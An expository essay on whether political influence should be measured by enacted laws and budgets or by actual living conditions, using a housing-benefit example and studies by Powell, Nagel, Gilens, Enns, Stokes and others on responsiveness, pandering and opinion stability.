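# Measuring Political Influence by Enacted Policies or by Actual Conditions

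## The stages between public preferences and living conditions

To measure how much influence people have over their country, political scientists need to measure both what people want and what those wants ought to affect. The choice of the second quantity is open to argument. It may be an act of government, such as a law or a budget, or the conditions in which people live, such as their income, their health or the safety of their streets. The two choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same country in the same year.

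In a country where many tenants are behind on their rent, voters might come to favour a higher housing benefit, a monthly payment that helps people on low incomes pay rent. The legislature votes to raise it from $400 to $500 and appropriates money for the increase, which gives the government legal authority to spend it. A benefits office checks each claim against the rules and pays the ones it approves. Rent arrears may or may not fall over the following months. They might not fall if landlords raise rents by as much as the benefit rose, a large employer closes, or half of the people who qualify never apply.

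Four things can change in this story. The *preference* is what voters want, here a more generous benefit. The *enacted decision* is a formal act of government, here the law that sets the rate and the appropriation that pays for it. The *delivered output* is what the administration does under that decision, including the claims it decides, how long it takes to decide them and how much it pays tenants. The *actual condition* is the situation people live in, here how many tenants owe rent and how much they owe. Each stage has its own data sources. Opinion polls cover preferences, the statute book covers decisions and the office's payment files cover outputs, while figures on arrears have to come from landlords, courts or household surveys.

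### Outputs and outcomes

The distinction between what a government does and what happens afterwards goes back at least to David Easton, who in two 1965 books described politics as a system that turns society's demands and support into binding decisions. Easton called the authorities' own decisions and actions *outputs*, and their further consequences *outcomes*. Anckar's *Persistens och nonpersistens som systemanalytiska nyckelbegrepp*, a Swedish-language critique of Easton's theory, quotes an image of the distinction in which an output is a stone landing in a pond, together with its first splash, and the outcomes are the ripples that widen and fade.

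In Easton's scheme, outputs also affect the surrounding society, and people's reactions reach the authorities as new demands. Tenants who still owe rent after the increase may press for another one, so a poll taken a year after the reform will partly reflect the reform's own effects.

Easton's "output" covers both the vote in the legislature and the payment from the benefits office. The four stages separate the two, because a vote does not guarantee a payment. Wlezien, in *On Policy Responsiveness*, notes that decisions and outputs often differ considerably, even where one would expect them to match. How closely outcomes follow outputs varies even more. Wlezien's example of a close link is access to abortion, which governments mostly control. Economic growth is much less closely linked to policy, because other causes typically have far larger effects. Rent arrears fall between these cases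 because the state sets the benefit, but wages and rents also affect who can pay.

### The chain of responsiveness

G. Bingham Powell's *The Chain of Responsiveness* (2004) gives the standard account of the stages leading up to a policy decision. It defines democratic responsiveness as what occurs when the democratic process induces a government to form and implement the policies that citizens want. The process starts with citizens' preferences, continues through voting, election results, the formation of governing coalitions and policymaking between elections, and ends with public policies. Powell's working paper *On Democratic Responsiveness* treats responsiveness as a quality that democracies have in different degrees rather than as part of the definition of democracy. On this view, a country can be a democracy even if its government is not very responsive.

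Any link can break, and Powell lists ways in which it happens. Applied to the housing benefit, they fall along the chain roughly as follows:

- Between preferences and votes, control over information can keep voters from learning which parties oppose the increase, and incoherent party programmes can leave them with no clear option to vote for.
- Between votes and seats, an unrepresentative election result can hand a majority to parties that most voters rejected.
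- Between seats and a governing majority, elected officials can switch parties after the election.
- Between the majority and the law, politicians can drop the policy they campaigned on (Powell's term is "bait and switch"), a president can rule by decree, or landlords can bribe the people who draft the bill.

Powell's definition mentions implementation, but all of these failures occur before implementation begins. Powell raises a different difficulty with policy outcomes. Factors that nobody controls also shape them, so it is hard to say what a responsive government would have achieved.

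Later versions of the chain tend to stop at a similar point. Isaza (2023), in *¿Es posible un gobierno que responda?*, sets out five steps, which add petitions and protests between elections and end with government decisions that match what citizens want. Isaza argues that public satisfaction, legitimacy and effective government are separate from one another and from responsiveness, and that many results depend on forces governments do not control, such as globalisation. This is a considered reason for ending the chain at decisions, but it leaves out whether arrears fell afterwards.

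Robert Dahl, on whom most of this literature draws, described democracy in 1971 as a government's continuing responsiveness to the preferences of its citizens as political equals. Readers of his text have disagreed over whether this responsiveness concerns only policies or extends to outcomes. Isaza cites Dahl's further requirement that institutions make government *policies* depend on votes and other expressions of preference. The Loop's *How three transformations blocked democratic responsiveness* takes Dahl's definition to mean that democracy concerns *outcomes* as well as procedures.

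### Influence as causal dependence

Powell's chain describes how opinion leads to policy. Measuring people's influence through that chain requires a definition of influence that yields a quantity. Jack Nagel provided one in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), and researchers on lobbying still rely on it. Under his definition, which Dür quotes in *Measuring Interest Group Influence* (2008), an actor has influence when what it wants an outcome to be helps to cause that outcome. In other words, people have influence over something to the degree that it would change if their preferences changed.

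This can be written down. Let X be the thing measured, p₀ the public's old preferences and p₁ its new ones. The influence of the change of opinion on X is

X(p₁) − X(p₀),

where outside circumstances are the same in both terms. Only one of the two values ever occurs. The researcher has to estimate the other, usually from places or periods in which opinion was different.

The formula doesn't specify what X is, so the meaning of X can easily shift. Dür explains influence as an actor's ability to shape a *decision* to her liking and then, "in other words", gives Nagel's phrase about an *outcome*. Treating the two as the same does no harm for a lobby that wants a clause in a directive, because the clause is the outcome it wants. But tenants want the rent paid, and the vote is a means to that. The invented figures below apply the formula to the housing benefit at each stage after the preference.

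| Stage | Variable (X) | If opinion had stayed the same | With the change of opinion | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted decision | Monthly benefit set by law | $400 | $500 | +$100 |
| Delivered output | Average monthly payment per qualifying household | $300 | $330 | +$30 |
| Actual condition | Share of tenants in arrears | 12% | 12% | 0 |

In this version, the office would have paid 75 per cent of qualifying households at the old rate. The higher rate attracts more claims than the staff can handle, so the office pays only 66 per cent. Landlords then raise rents, and the extra $30 does nothing to reduce arrears. A single change of opinion has raised the legal rate by 25 per cent and the money received by 10 per cent, but has not changed the number of tenants who owe rent. All three results are correct applications of Nagel's definition, so choosing among them requires a further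 argument about what democratic influence is for.

The formula also separates influence from the trend. Suppose instead that a recession begins just after the reform and arrears rise from 12 to 14 per cent, but would have risen to 15 per cent without the higher benefit. The change of opinion lowered arrears by one percentage point, even though they rose by two overall.

Counting satisfied preferences does not measure influence, because people can get what they want without affecting the outcome. According to *Power and Luck* (2012), the political theorist Brian Barry called this luck, meaning the probability of getting what you want without trying. A separate 2004 article by Powell applied the point to whole regimes, arguing that a benevolent dictator may do exactly what citizens want, but no institution reliably makes the dictator follow their wishes.

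Under Nagel's definition, people can have influence through their preferences without acting on them. This suits voters, most of whom take no political action between elections. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, gives the example of a mafia godfather whose henchmen carry out what they take to be his wishes before he has spoken. Legislators behave much like the henchmen when they raise the housing benefit because they expect to lose their seats otherwise. The voters influence them, since the law would have been different if the voters had wanted something else.

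Abizadeh goes further and argues that some power is not causal at all, and that people can exercise power effectively even when the result would have come about anyway. Suppose a court would have ordered the same $500 benefit if the legislature had refused. The rate would then have risen whatever voters wanted, so the formula puts their influence over it at zero. It would still be odd to call an electorate powerless when it had just pushed its bill through. That is a good reason not to treat influence, in Nagel's sense, as the whole of political power. It is a weaker objection to using the formula to find out whether laws or arrears depend on what people want, because in the court example the formula correctly shows that the rate does not.

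### Two variables in one budget

Measuring influence by budgets does not avoid the problem. A budget is both a political decision and a sum that somebody receives, but "the budget" can mean at least two variables. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) explains that when Congress makes appropriations, it votes on *budget authority*, the legal power to enter into commitments that will lead to spending. It does not vote directly on *outlays*, the money the government spends.

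The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) describes obligations as a step between budget authority and outlays. Once an agency has budget authority, it can incur an obligation, which is a legally binding commitment such as a contract to buy equipment. An outlay occurs when the agency pays the obligation by cheque or electronic transfer. Agencies must often commit their funds within a set period, typically one year or several, and any authority they have not committed by then lapses. Congress can also rescind funds it has already appropriated, as it did with $9.4 billion in 2025 at the President's proposal. A researcher who records funding when an appropriations act passes will therefore have a different series from one who adds up payments, and a change in the first series may not appear in the second until later.

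When a programme has a fixed appropriation, payments can fall short of it but cannot exceed it, because the law forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has provided. For programmes such as Social Security and unemployment insurance, however, standing laws let agencies pay everyone who qualifies without a new appropriation each year. According to the White House, annual appropriations account for only about a third of federal spending in a typical year. If the housing benefit worked like unemployment insurance, a rise in unemployment would increase its outlays even if no legislator had voted and no voter had changed their mind. Someone who used outlays to measure responsiveness could then mistake the effect of a recession for an effect of public opinion.

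Budget authority is an enacted decision. Outlays are closer to delivered output, but not identical to it. According to the CBO, an outlay can occur when a federal agency deposits grant money in a recipient's account. If the national government funded the housing benefit through grants to city offices, it would record an outlay as soon as a city received the money, perhaps weeks before any tenant did.

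### Three positions on what to measure

One view is that a measure of influence should use enacted decisions, as most statistical studies of opinion and policy do, because decisions are what elected representatives control. Another is that it should use actual conditions, because people want a higher housing benefit so that their housing is secure, and they gain little if the law changes but their rent arrears do not. A third is that researchers should measure decisions, outputs and conditions separately to see at which stage a change in preferences stops having an effect.

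An index built on one stage can stay level while another stage changes. If the benefits office lets its backlog double, an index of how closely laws follow opinion will not move. An index of arrears could hold steady through an economic boom while the legislature ignored its voters. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, an essay on quantitative studies of responsiveness, compares relying on the easiest data to looking for lost keys only under the lamppost, and adds that the greater risk here is too much confidence in whatever turns up. Data on laws and appropriations are the easiest to get. If AI hollowed out democratic control by changing how offices carry out the law, as some fear, an index of laws and appropriations could miss it entirely.

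## The case for measuring laws and budgets

Researchers who measure influence by laws and budgets usually think elections are meant to give citizens influence over policy. Gilens, in *Public Opinion and Democratic Responsiveness*, calls citizens' ability to influence public policy the "bottom line" of democratic government. On this view, the legislature that raised the housing benefit from $400 to $500 because voters wanted it did what a democratic legislature should do. The benefits office's later failures and the rise in rents matter a great deal to tenants, but they are evidence about administration and the housing market rather than about voters' influence.

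### An equation for policy and opinion

Most of this research rests on one equation, which Wlezien uses in a form that goes back to the political scientist Christopher Achen (1978):

policy = a + B × preferred policy + error

"Preferred policy" usually means the level that the median voter wants. The median voter is the one in the middle when all voters are ranked by how much they want. Researchers fit the equation to many cases, such as different countries or different years in one country. For example, if 50 cities each set their own monthly housing benefit, preferred policy is the amount that a city's median voter wants, and policy is the amount in the city's law.

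B is the difference in the legal benefit associated with a one-dollar difference in what voters want. If B is 1, a city whose voters want $100 more has a benefit $100 higher. If B is 0.5, the benefit is $50 higher, and if B is 0, the benefit is unrelated to what voters want. B can also exceed 1, in which case generous cities pay more than their voters want and strict cities pay less. If the relationship is causal, B is influence in Nagel's sense, per dollar of change in preferences.

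The intercept, a, shifts every law by the same amount. If B is 1 and a is −$50, each city pays $50 less than its voters want, even though the differences between cities' laws exactly match the differences in opinion. Voters can therefore strongly influence a policy without ever getting the level they prefer. Political scientists call a positive B *responsiveness* and an exact match, where a is 0 and B is 1, *congruence*.

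The error covers everything else that affects the law in a particular city, such as lobbying, a court ruling or a deal between coalition partners. B describes only the average, so even when B is 1, large errors mean that many cities have laws far from what their voters want.

No value of B marks a healthy democracy. In a reply to Wlezien, Scudder, a political theorist, and Grillos, an empirical political scientist, argue that the benchmark can be neither zero nor a perfect match. Some agreement would arise anyway, because voters and their representatives often want the same things, and a perfect match could let a majority strip a minority of its rights. They recommend comparing B across countries, periods and issues.

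### Gilens's 1,779 proposals

Few surveys ask people how large a benefit or budget they want. Many more ask whether they support a particular proposal, and Martin Gilens built the best-known dataset in the field from such questions.

Gilens collected national survey questions about proposed changes to US federal policy. Research assistants checked historical sources to see whether each change took place within four years of the survey. When a question named a figure, such as a minimum wage of six dollars, they counted the change as made if the government went at least 80 per cent of the way. They counted anything between 20 and 80 per cent as a partial change. The full dataset for 1981 to 2002 began with 1,863 questions, and dropping 84 partial changes left 1,779.

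Gilens next estimated support at different incomes. Because polling firms used different income brackets, Gilens placed each bracket at the midpoint of the percentiles it covered. If the poorest bracket held 10 per cent of respondents and the next held 30 per cent, their midpoints were the 5th and 25th percentiles. Gilens then fitted a curve through the brackets' answers and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which represent the poor, the middle and the affluent.

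Finally, Gilens regressed the outcome of each proposal on its support in each income group. The left side of the equation is now whether the change happened, and B is how much its chances rise with support. Across all proposals, B was positive for every group, though higher for the affluent (0.49) than for the poor (0.31). But a proposal that was popular with one group was usually popular with the others, so a group with no influence of its own could still appear to have some. To separate the groups' influence, Gilens kept only the proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. On the 723 proposals on which the poor and the affluent differed this much, B was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor.

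Gilens concluded in 2005 that when income groups disagree, policy is "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens". Enns reports in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026) that more than 8,250 academic works have cited this line of research. The "affluent" in the data are people at the 90th percentile of family income, which Enns puts at just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together.

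### Who wins when opinion divides by income

A simpler way to use the same data is to count each group's wins. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on 1,594 proposals, or 89.6 per cent of the total, and disagreed on the other 185.

| Position of the two majorities | Change made | Change not made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
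| Affluent in favour, middle opposed | 40 | 67 | 107 |
| Middle in favour, affluent opposed | 20 | 58 | 78 |
| Total | 60 | 125 | 185 |

The affluent won 98 times, or 53 per cent, which is not significantly different from half. In 40 of these cases a change they wanted was made, and in 58 a change they opposed was not. They did better than the middle at getting new policies, as the government made 37 per cent of the changes that only the affluent majority favoured and 26 per cent of those that only the middle majority favoured.

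These figures undermine the idea that the affluent always get their way, but they are weaker evidence of how much influence each group has. Two-thirds of the disputed proposals failed, so both groups owed most of their wins to the difficulty of passing anything in Washington, which is close to what Barry called luck. Wlezien adds that an even split would still fall short of the democratic ideal, because the affluent would never win these disputes if the middle were driving policy.

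Enns goes further and argues that Gilens's method created the gap in influence. The proposals on which rich and poor disagree fall into two sets, those the affluent like more than the poor do and those they like less. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor are more likely to pass. But at any given level of support among the poor, proposals that the affluent like more pass more often, and these proposals also tend to have less support among the poor. Pooling the two sets therefore makes the relationship between poor people's support and passage disappear, an example of Simpson's paradox. For the affluent, pooling has the opposite effect and overstates the relationship.

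Enns tested the explanation by generating 1,000 artificial datasets with the same patterns as the real one, except that the affluent and the poor had equal influence (a true B of 0.164 for each). Gilens's procedure gave a typical estimate of 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor, almost the same as in the real data. When Enns reanalyzed the real data and allowed the two sets of proposals to have different average chances of adoption, the estimated B was 0.31 for the affluent and 0.33 for the poor.

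Enns also simulated a country in which only the affluent mattered, and a corrected procedure still gave the poor a B of 0.31, so this method doesn't establish that rich and poor have equal influence. The groups' opinions are so similar that either can serve as a proxy for the other. Gilens encountered this problem in his early work on 754 questions from 1992 to 1998. When he included both groups in one regression, support among the poor appeared to reduce a proposal's chances, a result he called implausible.

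The data are better suited to measuring the influence of the public as a whole. In Enns's analysis, proposals with more public support are more likely to be enacted, even after allowing for the positions of 43 organised interest groups. The estimate for the public is 3.11, compared with 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions, although the difference between the public and business is not statistically significant.

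Other ways of measuring decisions give quite different impressions of the same country. Gilens found that policy agreed with the majority on 49 per cent of the questions from 1992 to 1998, whereas Alan Monroe had found 63 per cent for 1960 to 1979. Part of the decline may come from the questions, since Monroe's early data had about 16 a year and Gilens's had about 108, probably including many more on obscure issues. By contrast, Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson compared a broad public "mood" for more or less government with broad indicators of government activity in 2002, and reported an almost one-to-one relationship. Both kinds of result can be right, because a proposal with 80 per cent support may be far more likely to pass than one with 30 per cent and still fail more often than not.

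### Four advantages of decisions

A law has a date, a text and a record of who voted for it, so Gilens's assistants could check whether a policy change followed a survey within four years. Conditions such as rent arrears change every month, and a fall in March might be due to this year's reform, last year's or neither. Dates help to establish that opinion came before a law, but they don't prove that it caused the law. Gilens acknowledges that politicians may have persuaded the public, or that both may have reacted to the same events. Persuasion is a less plausible explanation for why individual senators' votes tend to follow opinion in their states, because in 1985 only 35 per cent of the public could name both of their senators.

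Researchers can also compare decisions with answers to poll questions. Pollsters can ask whether the housing benefit should rise to $500, and researchers can then check whether the law raised it. There is no comparable question about arrears, because almost everyone wants fewer tenants in debt. If preferences are the same in every city and every year, no statistical method can show how a change in preferences affects arrears.

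A match between a law and a survey answer can be misleading, though. Bartels points out in *Muddled Majority* that supporters of President George W. Bush's tax cuts often outnumbered opponents by two to one or more, while most Americans would have preferred smaller cuts spread more broadly. A researcher who compared the law with the yes-or-no question would record a success for public opinion. Similarly, voters might prefer a $500 benefit to the existing $400 one but like $450 best. Budgets are somewhat better because they are measured in dollars, but surveys tend to ask only whether the government should spend more or less, which shows the direction of the change people want but not its size.

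Outside shocks also disturb decisions less than they disturb conditions. This advantage is larger for economic growth than for access to abortion, Wlezien's two examples. If growth replaced policy on the left side of the equation, all of its causes other than public opinion would go into the error. If that made the variance of the error nine times as large, estimating B with the same precision would require nine times as many cases, other things being equal, or 270 years of annual figures instead of 30. For abortion, measuring access instead of law would make little difference, because access would be nearly as steady.

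The last advantage is that legislators are more clearly responsible for laws and budgets than for actual conditions. Voters can fairly blame legislators for how they vote, but legislators have much less control over whether landlords raise rents. Wlezien notes that it is hard to assign responsibility for conditions in most areas of government, and that politicians may have less reason to act when nobody can tell who caused what. But he also suggests that people may care more about results than about policies, and that where conditions are easier to see than laws, as with pollution, they may judge the policy by the conditions. Legislators who know this have a reason to consider a bill's effects as well as its text.

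### Institutions and their results

The economists Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer raised a related problem in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). Research on economic development often measured a country's institutions by ratings of how safe property was from seizure by the state. Glaeser and his co-authors objected that such ratings reflect what a government has chosen to do, whether or not anything obliges it to. A dictator who chooses not to seize property can score as well as a government constrained by courts and a constitution. Researchers who use the ratings to explain growth therefore mix the effects of good policy into their measure of institutions.

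Supporters of measuring decisions can make the same complaint about using arrears as a measure of democracy, since Powell's benevolent dictator might reduce arrears too. But a dictator can also pass a popular law, so measuring laws instead of conditions does not solve the problem. Applying Nagel's definition of influence does solve it, and a researcher can try to apply that definition to arrears as well as to laws. The argument is therefore a reason not to judge a democracy by the level of its results, but it is not a reason to ignore results altogether.

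Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, comes closer to rejecting results altogether. He considers four ways to measure the quality of a government's executive branch: its procedures, its capacity (resources and professional staff), its outputs and the autonomy of its bureaucracy. He rejects outputs, which in this debate include results in health and education, and settles on capacity and autonomy. The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* supports his position on the grounds that causality in policy outcomes is "notoriously hard to assign". It cites a British review led by the economist Anthony Atkinson, which defined the quality of a public service as the extra contribution it makes to the outcome. Measuring that contribution requires knowing what would have happened without the service.

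Fukuyama's argument only partly supports counting laws. The resources and independence of a benefits office are administrative features, and a dataset of statutes leaves them out too.

Some critics judge the measure by the quality of the policies that score well on it. Yglesias, in *Holding Politicians Accountable*, observes that responsiveness in Gilens's work was lowest in the mid-1960s, when Congress created the health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and highest in 2001–2004, which he considers a period of bad policymaking. He concludes that this kind of responsiveness cannot be very important. A defender can reply that the measure is meant to show whether laws follow public opinion, which even bad laws may do. This reply is sound, but it won't satisfy anyone who values democracy mainly for its effect on people's lives.

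### Symbolic laws

A more direct objection is that some laws are not meant to achieve much. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a law can reassure the public that the government is dealing with a problem while organised interests keep the material benefits. A legislature could pass a Tenants' Security Act that promises $500 a month but appropriates no money for it. In a dataset of laws, the Act would count as a success for the voters who demanded it.

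Supporters of measuring decisions have a good answer to this example, because they can check the budget as well as the statute. The budget would immediately reveal an unfunded promise. Gilens's 80 per cent rule also offers some protection, since it excludes laws that grant only a small part of what the survey question described.

These checks work less well for regulation. A law that requires landlords to repair damp flats costs the state little, and its effect depends on whether inspectors visit and impose fines. An inspectorate can spend its whole budget and hardly fine anyone. Edelman's argument suggests that such cases would bias estimates of influence, not just add random error. If legislators pass symbolic laws mainly when the public is demanding action and a well-organised group is resisting it, those laws will cluster where public support is high. An estimate of B based on statutes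 would then overstate voters' influence.

### Proposals that never reach a vote

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power both when they win an open dispute and when they keep a dispute from starting. If landlords persuade party leaders never to schedule a vote on the housing benefit, researchers have no defeated bill to count. They also have no decision to record when the benefit stays at $400 for ten years while rents climb, a form of what political scientists call policy drift.

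Gilens's design deals with part of this problem. He takes his proposals from opinion polls, so a proposal that Congress never debated still counts as a failure if a pollster asked about it. A study of votes in Congress would miss it. Branham and colleagues see another benefit in using polls, since survey organisations tend to ask about the important issues. But pollsters get many of their ideas about what is important from politicians and the news, so an interest group that keeps a subject out of both may also keep it out of the polls. Enns lists agenda-setting among the areas where unequal influence deserves more attention.

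How a study selects issues can change its result, even among issues that reached the agenda. *Democracy's Denominator* starts from hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000, instead of from poll questions, and finds that policy is mostly unrelated to opinion, and negatively related to it on prominent issues that attract media attention. Earlier studies that started from polls had consistently found that policy followed opinion most closely on the issues people cared about most.

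Every issue in the study had already reached the agenda, so this result does not test Bachrach and Baratz's claim. It does mean that an estimate of B applies only to the kind of list it came from, so a high figure based on poll questions may not hold for government as a whole. Researchers could include some of the missing proposals by asking people open questions about what they want changed and then checking whether any legislator took up their answers. This method would still measure decisions, but the public would help choose the proposals on the list.

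## The case for measuring actual conditions

The main argument for measuring influence by actual conditions is that people usually want a policy for its effects. Few supporters of a higher housing benefit, for example, would insist on it if there were a cheaper or more reliable way to help tenants pay their rent.

Even researchers who measure policy by budgets accept part of the argument for measuring conditions. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien observe that people want a growing economy, safe streets and good health care, and that American presidential candidates like to ask voters whether they are better off than four years ago. They still study policy, because politicians can influence conditions only through policy. They also point out that citizens care whether government action matches their views on matters such as abortion or going to war. On those subjects the decision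 itself may be most of what people want, so the argument for measuring conditions is stronger for rent arrears than for abortion law.

### Ends for citizens, means for representatives

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases his theory of democracy on this division. In his theory, citizens choose their society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve those aims. *Policy accommodation versus electoral turnover* (Bartle, Dellepiane Avellaneda and McGann, 2018) puts this in the traditional terms of representation, with the government acting as a delegate who follows instructions on ends and a trustee who uses its own judgement on means.

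Under this arrangement, voters would decide that fewer tenants should be behind on rent and how much extra tax they would accept for this. The government would choose between a higher benefit, new public housing and a limit on rents. Suppose a majority tells pollsters it wants the $500 benefit, but the government expects most of the money to end up with landlords and builds flats instead. If arrears fall, an index of laws would record a refusal, while an index of conditions, which Christiano's theory favours, would record a success.

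One reason to leave the means to others is that most people know little about them. Christiano (2019) cites surveys going back about sixty years in which between 30 and 60 per cent of respondents get basic political questions wrong. He does not conclude that voters are bad at promoting their interests, because people do just as badly on questions about the food they eat or the tax law they rely on, and still manage by taking cues from others who know more. He also cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 did much to improve the economic fortunes of Black southerners and of poor whites, many of whom literacy tests and poll taxes had kept from voting. This is evidence that political power affects conditions, although the Act changed who could vote rather than what voters wanted.

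Christiano at first thought it was enough for citizens to choose the aims and for somebody to pursue them faithfully. He later accepted the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija's criticism that citizens also need reasonable grounds for believing this is happening, and a way to respond when they stop believing it. Published figures on arrears would be one such ground.

Bartle and colleagues worry about governments that abuse the role of trustee. A government that ignores the public and claims to know better may be practising "benign despotism", so they think a gap between public opinion and policy needs explaining, even though it does not prove that representation has failed. They therefore prefer to test governments on total public spending, because ministers can claim expertise on how to design a benefit, but expertise cannot settle how large the state should be.

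### Presidents who dropped their promises

Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s had unusually clear cases of governments that rejected their voters' choice of means. Stokes, in *Mandates and Democracy* (2001), compared what presidential candidates said about the economy between 1982 and 1996 with what they did soon after winning. She placed both on one scale, from state intervention for economic security to market competition for efficiency. Many presidents governed roughly as they had campaigned, but about a dozen switched, mostly towards the market.

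Alberto Fujimori of Peru campaigned against sudden price increases, but ten days after taking office he ordered the largest in recent memory. Carlos Andrés Pérez of Venezuela promised a general wage increase, then assured a gathering of business leaders that there would be none. In Argentina, Carlos Menem hinted at suspending payments on the foreign debt, then made a former opponent who had wanted to repay it in full his chief debt negotiator.

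An index of policy would record these switches as striking failures of responsiveness. Stokes asked whether they were also failures of representation. Presidents might have changed policy to please special interests or to follow their own convictions at voters' expense. Or they might have believed that the unpopular policy would leave voters better off, and kept quiet about it because voters would not believe it would help them until they saw the results.

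To tell these explanations apart, Stokes looked at what voters did later. *Neoliberalism Without Mandates*, her chapter on their reactions, presumes that a switch was in voters' interest if they came to support the government that made it, and a betrayal if they came to revile it. As the political scientist Jorge Domínguez had noted, voters in the Dominican Republic and Venezuela punished the president's party at the next election. But in Argentina and Peru, where annual inflation had reached thousands of per cent and then fell steeply, voters approved constitutional changes that let the president run again and then re-elected him. Stokes concluded that some presidents switched because they thought the unpopular policies were best for their constituents. She still thought that broken promises harmed democracy, because voters whom politicians mislead about their choices may continue to misunderstand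 them.

Re-election is weak evidence that a policy served voters. Voters could not compare the economy they got with the one they would have had under the promised policies, and Fujimori had shut down Peru's congress in 1992, three years before his re-election. Later support for a policy also shows only that people liked its results. If a president had decided on market reforms before the campaign and would have carried them out whatever voters wanted, then voters had no influence on the reforms, even if they were pleased with them.

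### When following opinion makes things worse

The presidents Stokes studied defied public opinion. In *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts worked out mathematically when a leader would instead gain by pandering, which they defined as choosing a popular policy while believing that another would serve voters better.

In their model, a governor chooses between two policies. Voters think one of them is more likely to work, which makes it popular, but the governor has private information about which is better. A highly competent governor is always right, while a less competent one is sometimes wrong but still a better judge than the voters. Voters want a competent governor but cannot observe competence, and they may or may not find out before the election whether the policy worked.

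Some invented numbers show where the temptation comes from. Suppose voters put the chance that a higher housing benefit will work better than new flats at 60 per cent. Half of all governors and half of all challengers are competent, and the rest judge correctly 70 per cent of the time. If every governor acts on her own judgement, the competent ones choose the benefit 60 per cent of the time and the others 54 per cent (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). The probability that a governor is competent is therefore

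- 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.54) ≈ 53 per cent if she chose the benefit;
- 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.46) ≈ 47 per cent if she chose flats.

A challenger has a 50 per cent chance of being competent. Voters who have not yet seen results therefore do best to keep a governor who raised the benefit and replace one who built flats.

A less competent governor who judges that flats would work better has a 61 per cent chance of being right. If she builds them, she is re-elected only if voters see them succeed. If she raises the benefit instead, she is re-elected unless voters see it fail. Raising the benefit gives her the better chance of re-election unless voters are at least 82 per cent likely to learn the result in time. She may still build the flats if she cares enough about tenants. And if every weak governor pandered, raising the benefit would no longer suggest competence, so in equilibrium only some of them pander.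 Each time one does, an index of laws counts the decision as a success for public opinion, even though tenants can expect to be worse off.

Snyder (2011) recounts Shotts's favourite example. In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, faced a hard re-election campaign at the height of the anti-Communist scare. He proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear they were not Communists, seven months after denouncing a similar oath for university teachers. His later writings show that he thought the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably be ineffective. Shotts explains in Chipman (2016), *Political Machinations*, that the temptation to propose such policies is greatest when the race is close and the election is near, because voters then have little time to see what a policy does.

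Evidence from actual politicians fits the model but does not prove it. Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* reports that presidents whose approval ratings were well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This pattern would be expected if presidents pander when it could decide an election, but it does not show that their unpopular proposals were better for the public.

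In *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, Woon (2014) had volunteers play voters and politicians in a closely related laboratory game, in which voters never learned the results before voting. The voters rewarded popular choices, though less strongly than the theory predicts. Most of the politicians declined to pander, even though pandering would have earned them more. Woon cautions that professional politicians, unlike the volunteers, have survived a selection process.

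If pandering is common, voters could benefit from a weaker link between opinion and law. Vaccari (2024) reaches this conclusion in a model where unelected officials share control of policy. Once these officials have enough influence, politicians who share the voters' aims no longer gain by pandering. However, too much influence would let officials with other aims do damage.

### How firm opinions about policy are

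The pandering model treats opinions on policy as reasonable guesses about what will work, but the political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many of them are not. Researchers had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, each time asking whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers two years apart had a correlation of only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 would mean that everyone kept their relative position and 0 that earlier answers were no guide to later ones. The correlation over four years was about the same, when it should have been lower if people had been changing their minds gradually. Converse inferred that a small minority held firm opinions on the question and that everyone else answered more or less at random.

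Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the fault might lie with the questions. Suppose each answer combines a real opinion with random error caused by vague wording, and that real opinions account for a share *r* of the variation in answers. Then

correlation between answers = *r* × correlation between real opinions.

If *r* is 0.3 and nobody ever changes their mind, answers will correlate at 0.3 over both two years and four, which is the pattern that Converse took for random answering. After correcting for error, Achen estimated that real opinions were very stable. He also found that educated and politically interested people's answers contained nearly as much error as everyone else's, which is hard to explain if the error comes from not having an opinion.

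Griffin, in *Policy Alternatives and Political Leadership*, still writes that voters lack settled positions on most issues. Wlezien points out that most questions in Gilens's dataset offered no "don't know" option, which encourages people to guess. Averaging many answers removes much of the random error. Bartle and colleagues combined 287 questions on economic issues, which pollsters had put to the British public 2,087 times since 1945, into a single measure of the public's mood, which accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in the answers. But such an average shows only whether people want more or less government, and a legislature cannot use it to decide whether to set the housing benefit at $450 or $500.

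Achen's argument should make supporters of measuring conditions cautious about assuming, as they sometimes do, that people have firmer preferences about results than about policies. People would give stable answers if asked whether fewer tenants should be in debt, since nearly everyone would agree every time. But asking how much tax they would pay to achieve this would bring back all the problems of question wording.

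### Reacting to the air or to the law

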